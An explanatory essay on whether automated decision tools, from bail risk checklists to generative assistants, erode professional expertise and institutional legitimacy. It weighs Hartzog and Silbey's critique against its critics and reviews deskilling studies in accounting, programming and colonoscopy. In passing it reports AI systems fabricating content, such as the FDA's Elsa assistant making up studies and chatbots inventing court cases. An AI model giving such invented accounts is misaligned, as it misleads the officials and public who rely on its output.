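# How automated decision tools can erode professional expertise and institutional legitimacy

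## What do decision tools, expertise and legitimacy mean here?

An automated decision tool is software that scores a case, recommends a decision on it or decides it. Courts use such tools when they set bail, universities when they mark work or select applicants, and public agencies when they award benefits or look for fraud. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that found dozens of different tools in American criminal justice, with at least one in every state.

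People disagree sharply about what the tools do to the institutions that adopt them. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two law professors, calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", arguing that they wear away expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from each other. Supporters point to the failings of human officials. Judges make mistakes about who will come back to court, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judging, lists fatigue and a defendant's demeanour among the irrelevant things that can sway them. A tool that reduced those mistakes might let a court release more people with no rise in missed hearings or new arrests.

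Vocabulary is part of the trouble. "Algorithm" covers a paper checklist and a chatbot, a forecast and an order.

### Kinds of software

A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. To build one, statisticians use past cases to find which recorded facts were associated with the outcome. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use before trial, adds up whole-number weights for nine facts about the defendant and the case. Its designers derived the weights from about 750,000 past cases, but anyone can do the final sum by hand. Most risk scores in use are of this older statistical type, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers disagree about what is inside COMPAS, the best-known commercial score, and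 the company that sells it publishes little. Albright describes it as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions suggesting it is close to a simple weighted sum.

Fixed-rule automation applies rules that programmers wrote in advance, without making a forecast. For example, a benefits agency's system looks up the rate for a household's size and deducts the household's income. Such a system goes wrong when someone has written the wrong rule or entered the wrong income.

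A generative assistant, like a large language model, writes text on request, such as a summary of a case file, comments on an essay or a draft judgment. It counts as a decision tool when the user asks for text that recommends a decision. For example, a law clerk who asks for a draft ruling that names a winner is using it as a decision tool, but a clerk who only asks it to tidy up grammar is not.

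The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". This broad definition does not distinguish between systems by how much of the decision the software takes over.

### One bail case, four arrangements

Albright sorts decision-making into four settings, ranging from no software to software that decides the outcome. The study looks at bail in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A hypothetical defendant can show how the four settings differ. He has been arrested for theft, once missed a hearing and has another case pending.

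Without a decision tool, a pretrial officer (a court employee) interviews a man in jail, telephones a judge within 24 hours, and describes him and the alleged offence. The judge asks whatever she wants. A few minutes later, she decides whether he must post bail to get out.

To predict the man's risk, the officer also works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, and adds up the points. Kentucky's checklist turned 0 to 5 points into "low" risk, 6 to 13 into "moderate" and 14 to 24 into "high", and officers gave judges the label without the points. If the man gets 11, the judge hears "moderate", as she would if he had 6 or 13. She still has to decide what a moderate risk calls for. A score can rank defendants, but it doesn't show how many of them a county ought to hold.

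The third arrangement adds a recommendation, an explicit proposal to act in a certain way. In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate groups. The man's points are the same and so is his label. What the legislature added was a value judgement, or in Albright's words a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and the same predictions would have fitted a different one. Legislators worried about rising incarceration extended leniency to the moderate group; others might have kept it for the low. The judge could still override, meaning that she could make a decision that departed from the recommendation. She had to give a reason, and saying "flight risk" down the phone was enough. (A judge who demanded money from the same man a year earlier overrode nothing, since she had no recommendation to depart from.)

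In the last arrangement, a rule decides. The Kentucky law did not go this far, but such a rule could release a defendant with 13 points or fewer and require payment from one with 14 or more, without consulting a judge. The checklist score would be the same, but the judge could no longer act on something the checklist leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. Her tiredness and her dislike of the defendant's manner would no longer affect the decision either, and only evidence can settle which of these losses matters more. Much would also depend on the cutoff, and data alone cannot determine where it should be. A lower cutoff would require payment from more people who would have appeared in court anyway, while a higher one would release more people who will not appear.

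Whether a tool replaces a professional's judgment or only informs it has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A pencil-and-paper checklist can leave a judge with no say in the decision, while a neural network's output can be just one more piece of information for the judge to consider.

### Discretion and expertise

Discretion is an official's authority to choose among lawful decisions in an individual case. The judge's discretion in the man's case comes under more and more pressure across the four arrangements and disappears in the last. Legislatures were narrowing discretion long before they could use software to do it, for example through sentencing guidelines.

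Expertise is a trained ability to judge cases well, including those no written rule settles. It differs from discretion, since a new judge has full discretion over bail but may have little idea how to use it.

Statutes and manuals contain only part of what an expert knows. The rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that the expert cannot fully put into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives the example of investment banking, where filling in a financial model is standard procedure, but choosing the right model or noticing an anomaly that the standard checks would miss takes judgement. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that an art of this kind can be "passed on only by example from master to apprentice", and that the apprentice picks up rules the master does not know he is following.

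If that is right, the expert has to be present, and the expert's time limits how much anyone can pass on. It also means that routine work both gets the task done and teaches the junior who does it. People can learn alone by trial and error, but less well. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues at a Fortune 500 company, where younger engineers who sat with more experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. In a court, a clerk learns in a similar way when the judge critiques the clerk's memo. If software writes the memo, the court still gets it, but the clerk misses the lesson unless somebody arranges another one.

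Expertise is also a stock of know-how that an institution holds and hands down. In Hartzog and Silbey's example of a hospital, doctors and administrators each know particular things, but they treat patients through shared habits of delegating, deferring and checking one another's work. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) extends the idea to whole professions, where every employer hires from the same pool of experts. Hiring an experienced professional from a rival only moves expertise around. The pool refills only if someone trains beginners, and each employer would prefer that another employer did the training. A shrinking pool can look healthy for years because the existing experts still do their jobs well.

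Medical writing often describes the damage as deskilling or never-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, which can happen to a judge with twenty years on the bench. Never-skilling is a newcomer's failure to acquire an ability because a tool does the work that would have taught it, which is a risk for a clerk who started last month. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which people absorb a tool's errors into their own reasoning.

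People can also use a tool badly without having lost any skill. Automation complacency means monitoring a tool less closely than its error rate warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that it appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means giving a tool's output more weight than it deserves. It takes two forms, which Greengrass calls commission (following wrong advice) and omission (missing what the tool missed). A judge makes an error of commission if she releases a man as "low" risk when the officer has scored somebody else's record, and an error of omission if she never asks about threats to a witness because the checklist didn't mention them.

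### Institutions and organisations

In *What Are Institutions?*, Hodgson (2006) defines institutions as systems of established social rules that structure how people deal with one another. The rule of law is one such institution. Its norms require judges to give reasons and treat like cases alike, and it assigns roles to judge, advocate and accused that outlast the people who fill them. A county court is an organisation, with members, a chain of command and a budget. The economist Douglass North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to the players. Hodgson warns against taking the comparison too literally, because an organisation has its own internal rules and is therefore a special kind of institution.

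The distinction still matters because a tool can help the organisation while hurting the institution. A court that gets through its bail list in half the time has become a more efficient organisation. But if it did so because its judges stopped giving reasons and pointed to the tool's score instead, the rule of law in that county is weaker, and the court's annual statistics may not show it.

Here, an institution's "deliberative structure" means the steps at which it gives reasons, hears objections and reconsiders its decisions. These steps include hearings and appeals in courts and agencies, and peer review in universities. Because they are slow, they are an obvious target for cost-cutting. They also need to be used to have much effect. Hodgson argues that rules exist through shared habits, so a law that everybody ignores is not a rule, and that institutional powers can lapse when people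 exercise them too seldom. By the same reasoning, a right to appeal against an automated decision adds little if nobody ever appeals.

### Legitimacy, and why expertise supports it

Normative legitimacy is an institution's actual right to decide, whatever people believe about it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the institution has that right, which researchers can measure with surveys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the second idea to the sociologist Max Weber. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. If a well-liked judge secretly sells lenient bail, the town still trusts her court, even though she has no right to the obedience she gets.

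Courts, universities and agencies owe their authority partly to statutes, appointments and fair procedure, and in large part to competence. Competence matters because, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued, an authority has a claim on people when they do better, by their own reasons, to follow it than to work things out for themselves. Neighbours quarrelling over a boundary do better to accept a ruling from someone who knows land law and has no stake in the dispute. An employer cannot examine every applicant in anatomy, so it relies on the medical school. Few residents can test their own drinking water, so they depend on an agency that employs chemists. Hartzog and Silbey similarly claim that an institution lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its competence.

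A loss of expertise therefore threatens both the right to decide and the public's belief in that right, though not necessarily at the same speed. But Raz's reasoning can also support the use of tools. If a score predicts missed court dates better than the judge does, competence is a reason to give the score more weight, so defenders of the tools can argue from the same premise as their critics.

### Three questions to keep apart

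Researchers measure a tool's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what people went on to do. The share of correct predictions is a poor guide, because if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless. A common alternative is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.64 to 0.73 from a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, so these tools do better than chance but are still often wrong.

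To find out whether a tool improves people's decisions, we have to compare decisions made with it to decisions made without it. A tool can predict fairly well and still do worse than judges. Even a tool that does better than judges may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. Accuracy is also only part of a good decision, since a sentencing judge has to consider deterrence and retribution as well as risk.

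*Does the institution keep its skill and standing over time?* An institution can make good decisions this year while losing either. Greengrass points out that two consultations can end in the same diagnosis but give the doctor very different amounts of practice, so the proposed test is how doctors later perform with the AI switched off. A court could similarly withdraw the score for a month and see how its judges set bail. It would also need to know whether its new clerks are learning, and whether the public still accepts its rulings and has good reason to. Lovett regards the gap between assisted performance and unaided ability as established by direct measurement, but describes the loss of expertise across a whole profession as predicted but not yet observed.

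## Why might automated tools damage institutions even when they work?

Hartzog and Silbey, in a 2026 *UC Law Journal* article, think an automated decision tool can damage an institution by giving it right answers, a harm that better engineering would not cure. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, sums up their view by saying that in most instances AI is "working exactly as intended" while it does the damage. Complaints about these tools usually concern errors, such as a risk score that exaggerates the danger from one group of defendants or a chatbot that invents a court case.

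The article covers more than decision tools. By "AI systems" Hartzog and Silbey mean large language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated-decision systems such as those that moderate online content. They don't number their premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions live by expertise that people hand on to one another at work, for example when one employee takes over a job from another and adapts it to new circumstances.
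2. AI output looks accurate and costs little, so people hand their judgement over to it, and employers short of money replace staff with it.
3. When the output is right, the staff get less practice and their employers value them less. The institution loses its most dependable way of keeping its knowledge up to date.
4. When the output is wrong, somebody has to find the mistake and repair it, or the public lives with the result.
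5. Automation also hides the rules an institution applies, and removes the moments at which someone could have stopped to think or object.
6. An institution whose members cannot see, question or revise its rules stops adapting, and people have less reason to accept what it decides.

Hartzog and Silbey's third criticism is that automated tools isolate people. In their view, people who deal with software instead of each other lose the solidarity and tolerance for friction they need to argue in good faith.

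### Right answers and wrong answers

The prediction that people will defer to AI systems rests on the concept of an affordance, a property of an object that suggests how to use it. A coffee mug, for example, lends itself to lifting and drinking. On this account, AI systems lend themselves to deference because confident prose and exact-looking numbers make their output seem finished. But people don't always do what a design suggests. A judge who distrusts a risk score can ignore it, which preserves her skill but wastes the money the county spent on the tool.

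Hartzog and Silbey base their claim that skills fade on early research, including a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Tests of unaided performance would be better evidence than self-reports. Even if skills do fade, the institution may be no worse off. It matters little that a clerk can no longer work out a release date by hand if the clerk can still tell when the computer's date is absurd. And a judge who spends less time on easy bail cases could spend more on hard ones. Hartzog and Silbey expect institutions to use the time saved to cut staff instead, which is plausible but depends more on budgets than on the software.

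People also lose practice when they delegate to other people. A senior judge whose clerks draft her opinions drafts less herself, but the clerks get that practice, and some of them will become judges. When a court delegates the drafting to software, nobody gets the practice. This seems the best reason to think that an accurate tool can do harm.

Hartzog and Silbey cite reports that Elsa, an AI assistant at the US Food and Drug Administration, made up studies. They also cite research on "workslop", AI output that creates work for whoever receives it, in which 42% of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy. They add that language models will always make some things up, for mathematical reasons. But we can't infer from this how many errors they will make. Human officials make mistakes too, and courts of appeal exist partly to correct them. A fair test would count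 the errors that remain after checking, both with and without the tool, and include the time and money spent on checking.

A tool's wrong answers and the loss of skill caused by its right answers are more harmful together than apart, because people need that skill to catch the errors. A clerk who has read five hundred accurate case summaries may be badly prepared to notice when one omits the key witness. Even so, these harms do not necessarily outweigh the tool's benefits. A tool could leave a court's clerks somewhat less skilled and still improve the court's decisions, at least while enough people can check its output.

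### Hidden rules, and where the judgement goes

Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 in back taxes. The office cannot explain how its AI system reached the figure, but assumes the system is thorough and unbiased. They also imagine a judge who passes an unusually long sentence because her software has balanced deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution in a way nobody can inspect. They call such decisions illegitimate because nobody can give the person affected a reason or tell whether the next person would get the same treatment. They add that some considerations, such as whether an offender "takes responsibility", require a story about the case and cannot be reduced to a probability.

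Both examples assume a tool that nobody can explain. The Kentucky bail checklist, however, was open to inspection, including both the sum and the rule attached to it. Before the 2011 law, a judge's own rule for moderate-risk defendants might have existed only in her head. Software sometimes forces an institution to write down a rule it had never stated. Whether automation hides rules depends on the type of software and on what the institution publishes, so the criticism applies much better to a language model or a secret commercial score than to a checklist. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article warmly but has a similar reservation. He wants "Generative" in its title because he thinks its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every conceivable kind of AI.

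In a footnote, Hartzog and Silbey credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with the view that AI moves human judgement more than it replaces it. On this view, the people who design the system make the decisions earlier, and they may know about coding rather than, say, healthcare.

If an automated tool moves judgement from one person or body to another, we can ask who has it now and who can hold them to account. In Kentucky, some of it moved from judges to an elected legislature, which voters can remove. With a commercial score, some of it moves to a company that may not publish its method. Whoever designs the tool, a mistake in the design affects every case of the same kind, while a bad judge's mistake affects only her own cases. One correction can put all those cases right, but only if someone is in a position to notice the mistake. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, two law professors, have argued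 that agencies that automate in this way undercut the expertise that justified giving them power.

### Can AI help an institution adapt?

Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system relies only on the past data its makers gave it, and that it can recombine old ideas but rarely produces an original one. They cite *AI Snake Oil*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that predictive AI predicts well only "if nothing else changes". This is a fair worry about risk scores. If a county starts sending text-message reminders of court dates, a score built on older cases will overstate how many people fail to appear. Statisticians can update the score, but somebody has to realise that it needs updating.

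The claim about originality looks weaker now than when it was made, because AI has since produced mathematics that is hard to describe as a drift towards the average of what people already knew. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is impractical. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The models produced 17.4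 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, but no program can check whether a ten-month prison sentence was right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Much of what courts and agencies do is closer to open-ended tasks.

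Regardless of their originality, the October proofs also support Hartzog and Silbey. According to Aaronson, it appeared the day after the release that almost nobody understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without AI help. Mathematicians had the theorem without the understanding that someone would normally have gained by finding it, and they had to start working towards that understanding afterwards.

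Adapting also takes courage. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it up the chain of command. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no standing from which to defy a superior. The ability to produce clever proofs doesn't give it either. But one famous override cannot show that overrides are good on average. A judge who departs from a tool's recommendation may have noticed something it missed, or she may be reacting to the defendant's appearance. We need the outcomes of many cases to tell which is more common.

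### Is the design at fault, or the way people use it?

Hartzog and Silbey write that AI will wear institutions down when people use it as its designers intended, and that even the best deployments do substantial harm. They deny that it is a neutral tool which people happen to misuse. Yet their closing warning, quoted in a Harvard research centre's summary of their work, is about "ubiquitous and indiscreet deployment", which is a different claim. A court should keep the tools out altogether if every use does serious damage, but it needs good rules about where to use them if the damage comes from using them everywhere and without care.

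Hartzog and Silbey accept that AI might live up to its promise if people found shortcuts less tempting. But they doubt that safeguards will hold where staff have strong reasons to make money or finish quickly, so they are unimpressed by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson's proposal to allow AI into bureaucracies only where humans stay accountable and can verify it. Their doubt is reasonable, since we blame the design of a car that is safe only with a perfect driver. On their account, though, the harm depends on workloads and incentives as well as on the software, and an institution can partly control those workloads and incentives.

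Hartzog and Silbey describe how law schools responded when commercial legal databases offered universities cheap access on condition that the schools trained students to use their products. The schools built free public collections of legal materials and helped others do the same. Hartzog and Silbey's leading example of institutional damage is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which used AI while it pushed experts aside and eliminated jobs. It is difficult to know how much AI contributed, because a government determined to shrink its agencies could have dismissed the same people without it.

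Their remedies are also milder than their diagnosis. They want to ban certain practices that do more harm than good, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, and they dismiss ethics principles, individual consent and risk-management guardrails as inadequate. Deciding which practices to ban requires weighing each one's benefits against its harms.

### Compared with what?

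Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what they are comparing AI with, since they never quite say. He suspects they have in mind ideal institutions, with courts that always hold power to account and universities devoted to free inquiry, when they should be comparing AI with the institutions we have. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed AI help is often no help.

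In April 2026, Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, published a review of both pieces by the law professor Paul Horwitz. He notes drily that law deans have donors and competitors to think about, and that Perlman disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped draft the text. The question is a good one regardless of who wrote it. Hartzog and Silbey grant that institutions have long been fragile and ineffective. They say only that adding AI will make institutions worse, and don't promise that removing it would make them better.

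Perlman's question weakens their complaint about hidden rules more than their complaint about expertise. A judge who says "flight risk" over the telephone is not giving much of a reason either. But even a mediocre court can get worse, and it will if its clerks stop learning. To judge the tool's effect, we would need to know how that court would have fared over the same years without it.

Horwitz raises a different objection, that the decline came before AI. Polls had shown trust in institutions falling for years before chatbots could have been the cause. He recalls how *New York Times* reporters revolted in 2020 against James Bennet, the editor of its separate opinion pages, and how the publisher gave in to them. Horwitz sees this as a collapse of respect for roles and hierarchy, which is one of the effects Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to have. He calls AI an "accelerant" of a decline already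 under way. AI can still do harm on this account, but a drop in public trust after a court buys software proves very little about whether the software caused it.

Horwitz also sees a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to each use of AI separately, seeking the most benefit with the least harm to institutions. Hartzog and Silbey make more sense if we read them as applying a precautionary principle, which holds that a threat of catastrophic and irreversible loss justifies action before there is proof.

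Much depends on which losses are irreversible. A county that regrets adopting a bail-scoring tool can drop it next month, and its judges will probably remember how to set bail. A profession that has trained few beginners for fifteen years may not have enough people left to teach new ones. Precaution seems right for irreversible losses but excessive for reversible ones. Refusing a technology also carries risks. Horwitz mentions newspaper typesetters whose strike against computers failed to keep them out but helped close four newspapers.

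### Reform as a third position

Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously a person takes its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. Many AI chief executives see the power and overlook the obstacles. Many defenders of existing professions do the opposite, and insist that technology fit around procedures they treat as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and expect the pace of transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They value institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

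Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether drug testing could be faster and more efficient. In a court, the same approach would mean finding out which parts of a hearing give people a real chance to object and which only take up time.

Hartzog and Silbey value institutions for their ability to change, so they are not quite defending the status quo. The disagreement is over whether AI can play a part in that change. Narayanan and Kapoor's book supplied some of the case against predictive AI, yet they are much less gloomy about what institutions can do about it. They published an earlier version of this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right that change will be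 slow, courts and universities have time to redesign how they train people. But slow change is easy to miss, and Kapoor and colleagues have so far published a research agenda, without evidence that any particular reform preserves skill.

### What the evidence would have to establish

Because the decline began before the tools arrived, a simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether the tools contributed to it. Comparing agencies with and without tools is also unreliable, because the agencies that buy software may already be short of staff and behind on their cases. Researchers need similar institutions that adopted a tool at different times, or an experiment that assigns it at random.

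Researchers would need a comparison showing that using the tool leaves people less able to do the work unaided, and that beginners who train with it learn less. They would then have to connect this loss of skill to the institution's decisions. A court could have weaker clerks but no more wrongful detentions if it keeps a few specialists to check the difficult cases. The cases the tool gets wrong matter most here, and averages can hide them.

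The claim about hidden rules and lost dissent needs separate evidence. Researchers could look at how often officials give reasons specific to the case, how many people appeal, and how many appeals succeed. A fall in appeals could mean that people are content with the decisions or that they have given up. To test whether institutions stop adapting, researchers could measure how long an agency takes to notice and correct a faulty rule before and after it automates.

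The last step is a loss of legitimacy. Surveys can measure whether the public trusts a court that uses a risk score, but not whether the court has the right to decide. Hartzog and Silbey tend to treat trust and legitimacy as the same thing, but an agency that hides its rules well might keep the public's trust for years after it has stopped deserving it.

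## Do professionals lose skill when a machine does part of the work?

Hartzog and Silbey's argument depends on people getting worse at their jobs because software does those jobs well. Engineers were already worried about this happening in factories more than forty years ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described plant operators who had once run an industrial process by hand and now watched a computer run it. They still had to notice when the computer went wrong, work out why, and take over.

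An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting in both directions. Bainbridge observed that this skill fades when people don't use it, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. He gets even less practice as the computer becomes more reliable. He still has to take over in an emergency, which may be harder than anything he did when he ran the process by hand.

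Steadying a chemical plant by hand is partly a physical skill, but a judge or a tax official relies mostly on knowledge and reasoning. A study of an accounting firm shows how mental skills like these can disappear.

### The accountants who had to start again

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European firm of nearly 1,000 people, which they call AccComp, that keeps the books for other companies. Some of its accountants tracked how fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, lose value over time. In that country, the tax rules and the accounting rules often give different figures. Suppose a machine loses €10,000 of value this year in a client's accounts but €25,000 on its tax return. Somebody has to keep track of the €15,000 difference, and of every other asset's difference, or nobody will later be able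 to explain why the two sets of figures disagree.

In 2008 AccComp bought a program to do this. It calculated the depreciation, kept up with changes in the law and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. In 2015 the managers scrapped it because they wanted a single company-wide accounting system, and the new system had no special function for fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how to do the work. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old program had always done it and the accountants hadn't realised it was a step. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the company that made the old program.

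Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a set of feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. An accountant can make tedious work less of a burden by attentively following each step, keeping up with the law and checking the result. This is slow at first, but the work gets easier as she improves. Or she can give the work to software, which brings immediate relief. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee when short of sleep. Coffee does little harm to someone who also goes to bed on time, and an accountant can likewise use the software and still check what it does.

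Software that is always right makes it hard to keep checking. An accountant who uses it stops paying attention, and her skill fades. Doing the work herself would now be harder, so she depends on the software more and pays even less attention. Because the software improves the firm's results, her managers see no reason to insist on training, and without that pressure the staff let their knowledge decline further.

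Nobody noticed the accountants losing skill because nothing went wrong. Before 2008, the tax office had often asked them about errors and unclear entries. The accountants found these questions a nuisance but learned from them what they had misunderstood. The program almost eliminated the questions. Managers saw good reports arriving on time, and the accountants felt no loss because they never had to try the work without help. One of them said of the program's report that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

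AccComp had taken precautions. The program could show the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at it. One employee, the "key user", went to outside courses, which were voluntary for everyone else, and taught the others. One accountant remembered tuning out during the internal sessions, and no one tested what the staff knew. If a director had asked in 2014 whether the firm still had expertise in fixed assets, the answer would probably have been yes. The key user left soon after the managers dropped the program.

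This evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, many of them looking back over several years, and the researchers had no test of anyone's skill from before the program arrived. Some of the skill that AccComp seemed to have lost had never been there, because two of the accountants joined the department at around the same time as the program and never learned the finer points.

The firm recovered. The accountants took apart old spreadsheets to see how the program had calculated its figures, and the managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, skills were clearly improving. This took about two years, even with a written tax code to study and outside experts to call. It would have been much harder if every other firm had automated the same work and lost the same skills.

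### Ten years to learn a two-year job

A newcomer who starts after the tool arrives has no earlier skill to rely on. Suppose a trainee caseworker must decide 500 disability claims before her supervisor can trust her to work alone. Without the tool, she decides 250 a year and is ready in two years. If the tool decides 80% of those claims, she decides only 50 a year and needs ten years.

The agency could give the remaining claims to fewer trainees. If it used to train five people on 1,250 claims a year, it could use the 250 that are left to train one person in the usual two years, and would get one new expert instead of five. Either way, the agency still decides as many claims as before, so no backlog builds up that would lead anyone to notice the problem.

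This assumes that the trainee learns nothing from the claims the tool decides. If she reads the tool's decisions on those 200 claims and learns a quarter as much from each as she would from deciding it herself, they are worth 50 claims. She then gets the equivalent of 100 claims a year and is ready in five years. If she learns as much from reading a decision as from making one, the delay disappears. If the tool explains its decisions better than a busy supervisor does, she could be ready sooner than she would be without it.

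How much a beginner learns also depends on which claims the tool handles. It will probably handle the easy ones and leave her the hard ones. Those may teach her more, or they may be too difficult for someone who hasn't done easier ones first.

How much people learn from a task that AI helped them with is an empirical question, and researchers have started to measure it.

### Learning with an assistant

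Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial with 52 programmers, most of whom wrote software for a living. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

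The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (The paper gives the difference as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%.) The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. The AI group didn't save much time, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

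The results depended largely on what people asked the AI to do. Four programmers had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the people without AI. Two had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked, and they scored 86%. Four kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors. They were the slowest and had the lowest score, 24%.

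The groups were too small to prove much. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway. But the scores suggest that the caseworker could learn almost nothing from her 200 assisted claims, or nearly as much as she would alone, depending on what she does with them.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants they told not to use it did so anyway. They had to switch to a different recruitment service and watch recordings of participants' screens.

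A much larger set of experiments tested how people perform just after they lose access to AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 adults online and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had started with the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

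Part of that gap probably came from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the AI could reach three by copying its answers, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's fractions before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

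Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, but the AI users had missed some practice. The people without AI had just done a dozen problems and seen their mistakes corrected, while most of the AI users in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that the AI users had also got used to instant answers, which made working alone feel slow and tiresome. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no AI. As with the programmers, the participants chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain the difference.

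Both papers describe randomised trials, so we can be fairly confident that access to AI caused the lower scores. Neither shows whether the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the difference would last until the next day or build up over months of use. Their participants also earned the same amount however badly they did, whereas a caseworker whose decision affects someone's rent may try harder when the software goes down.

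### Experienced doctors

To find out whether people lose a skill they have had for decades, we need to follow professionals at work. Researchers have done this with colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Newer equipment uses AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen.

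Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could measure how doctors performed without it. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from -10.5 to -1.6 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its true size could be anywhere from slight to severe.

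The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They are very unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors came to rely on the marker and became less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, they were looking less carefully and might have recovered quickly.

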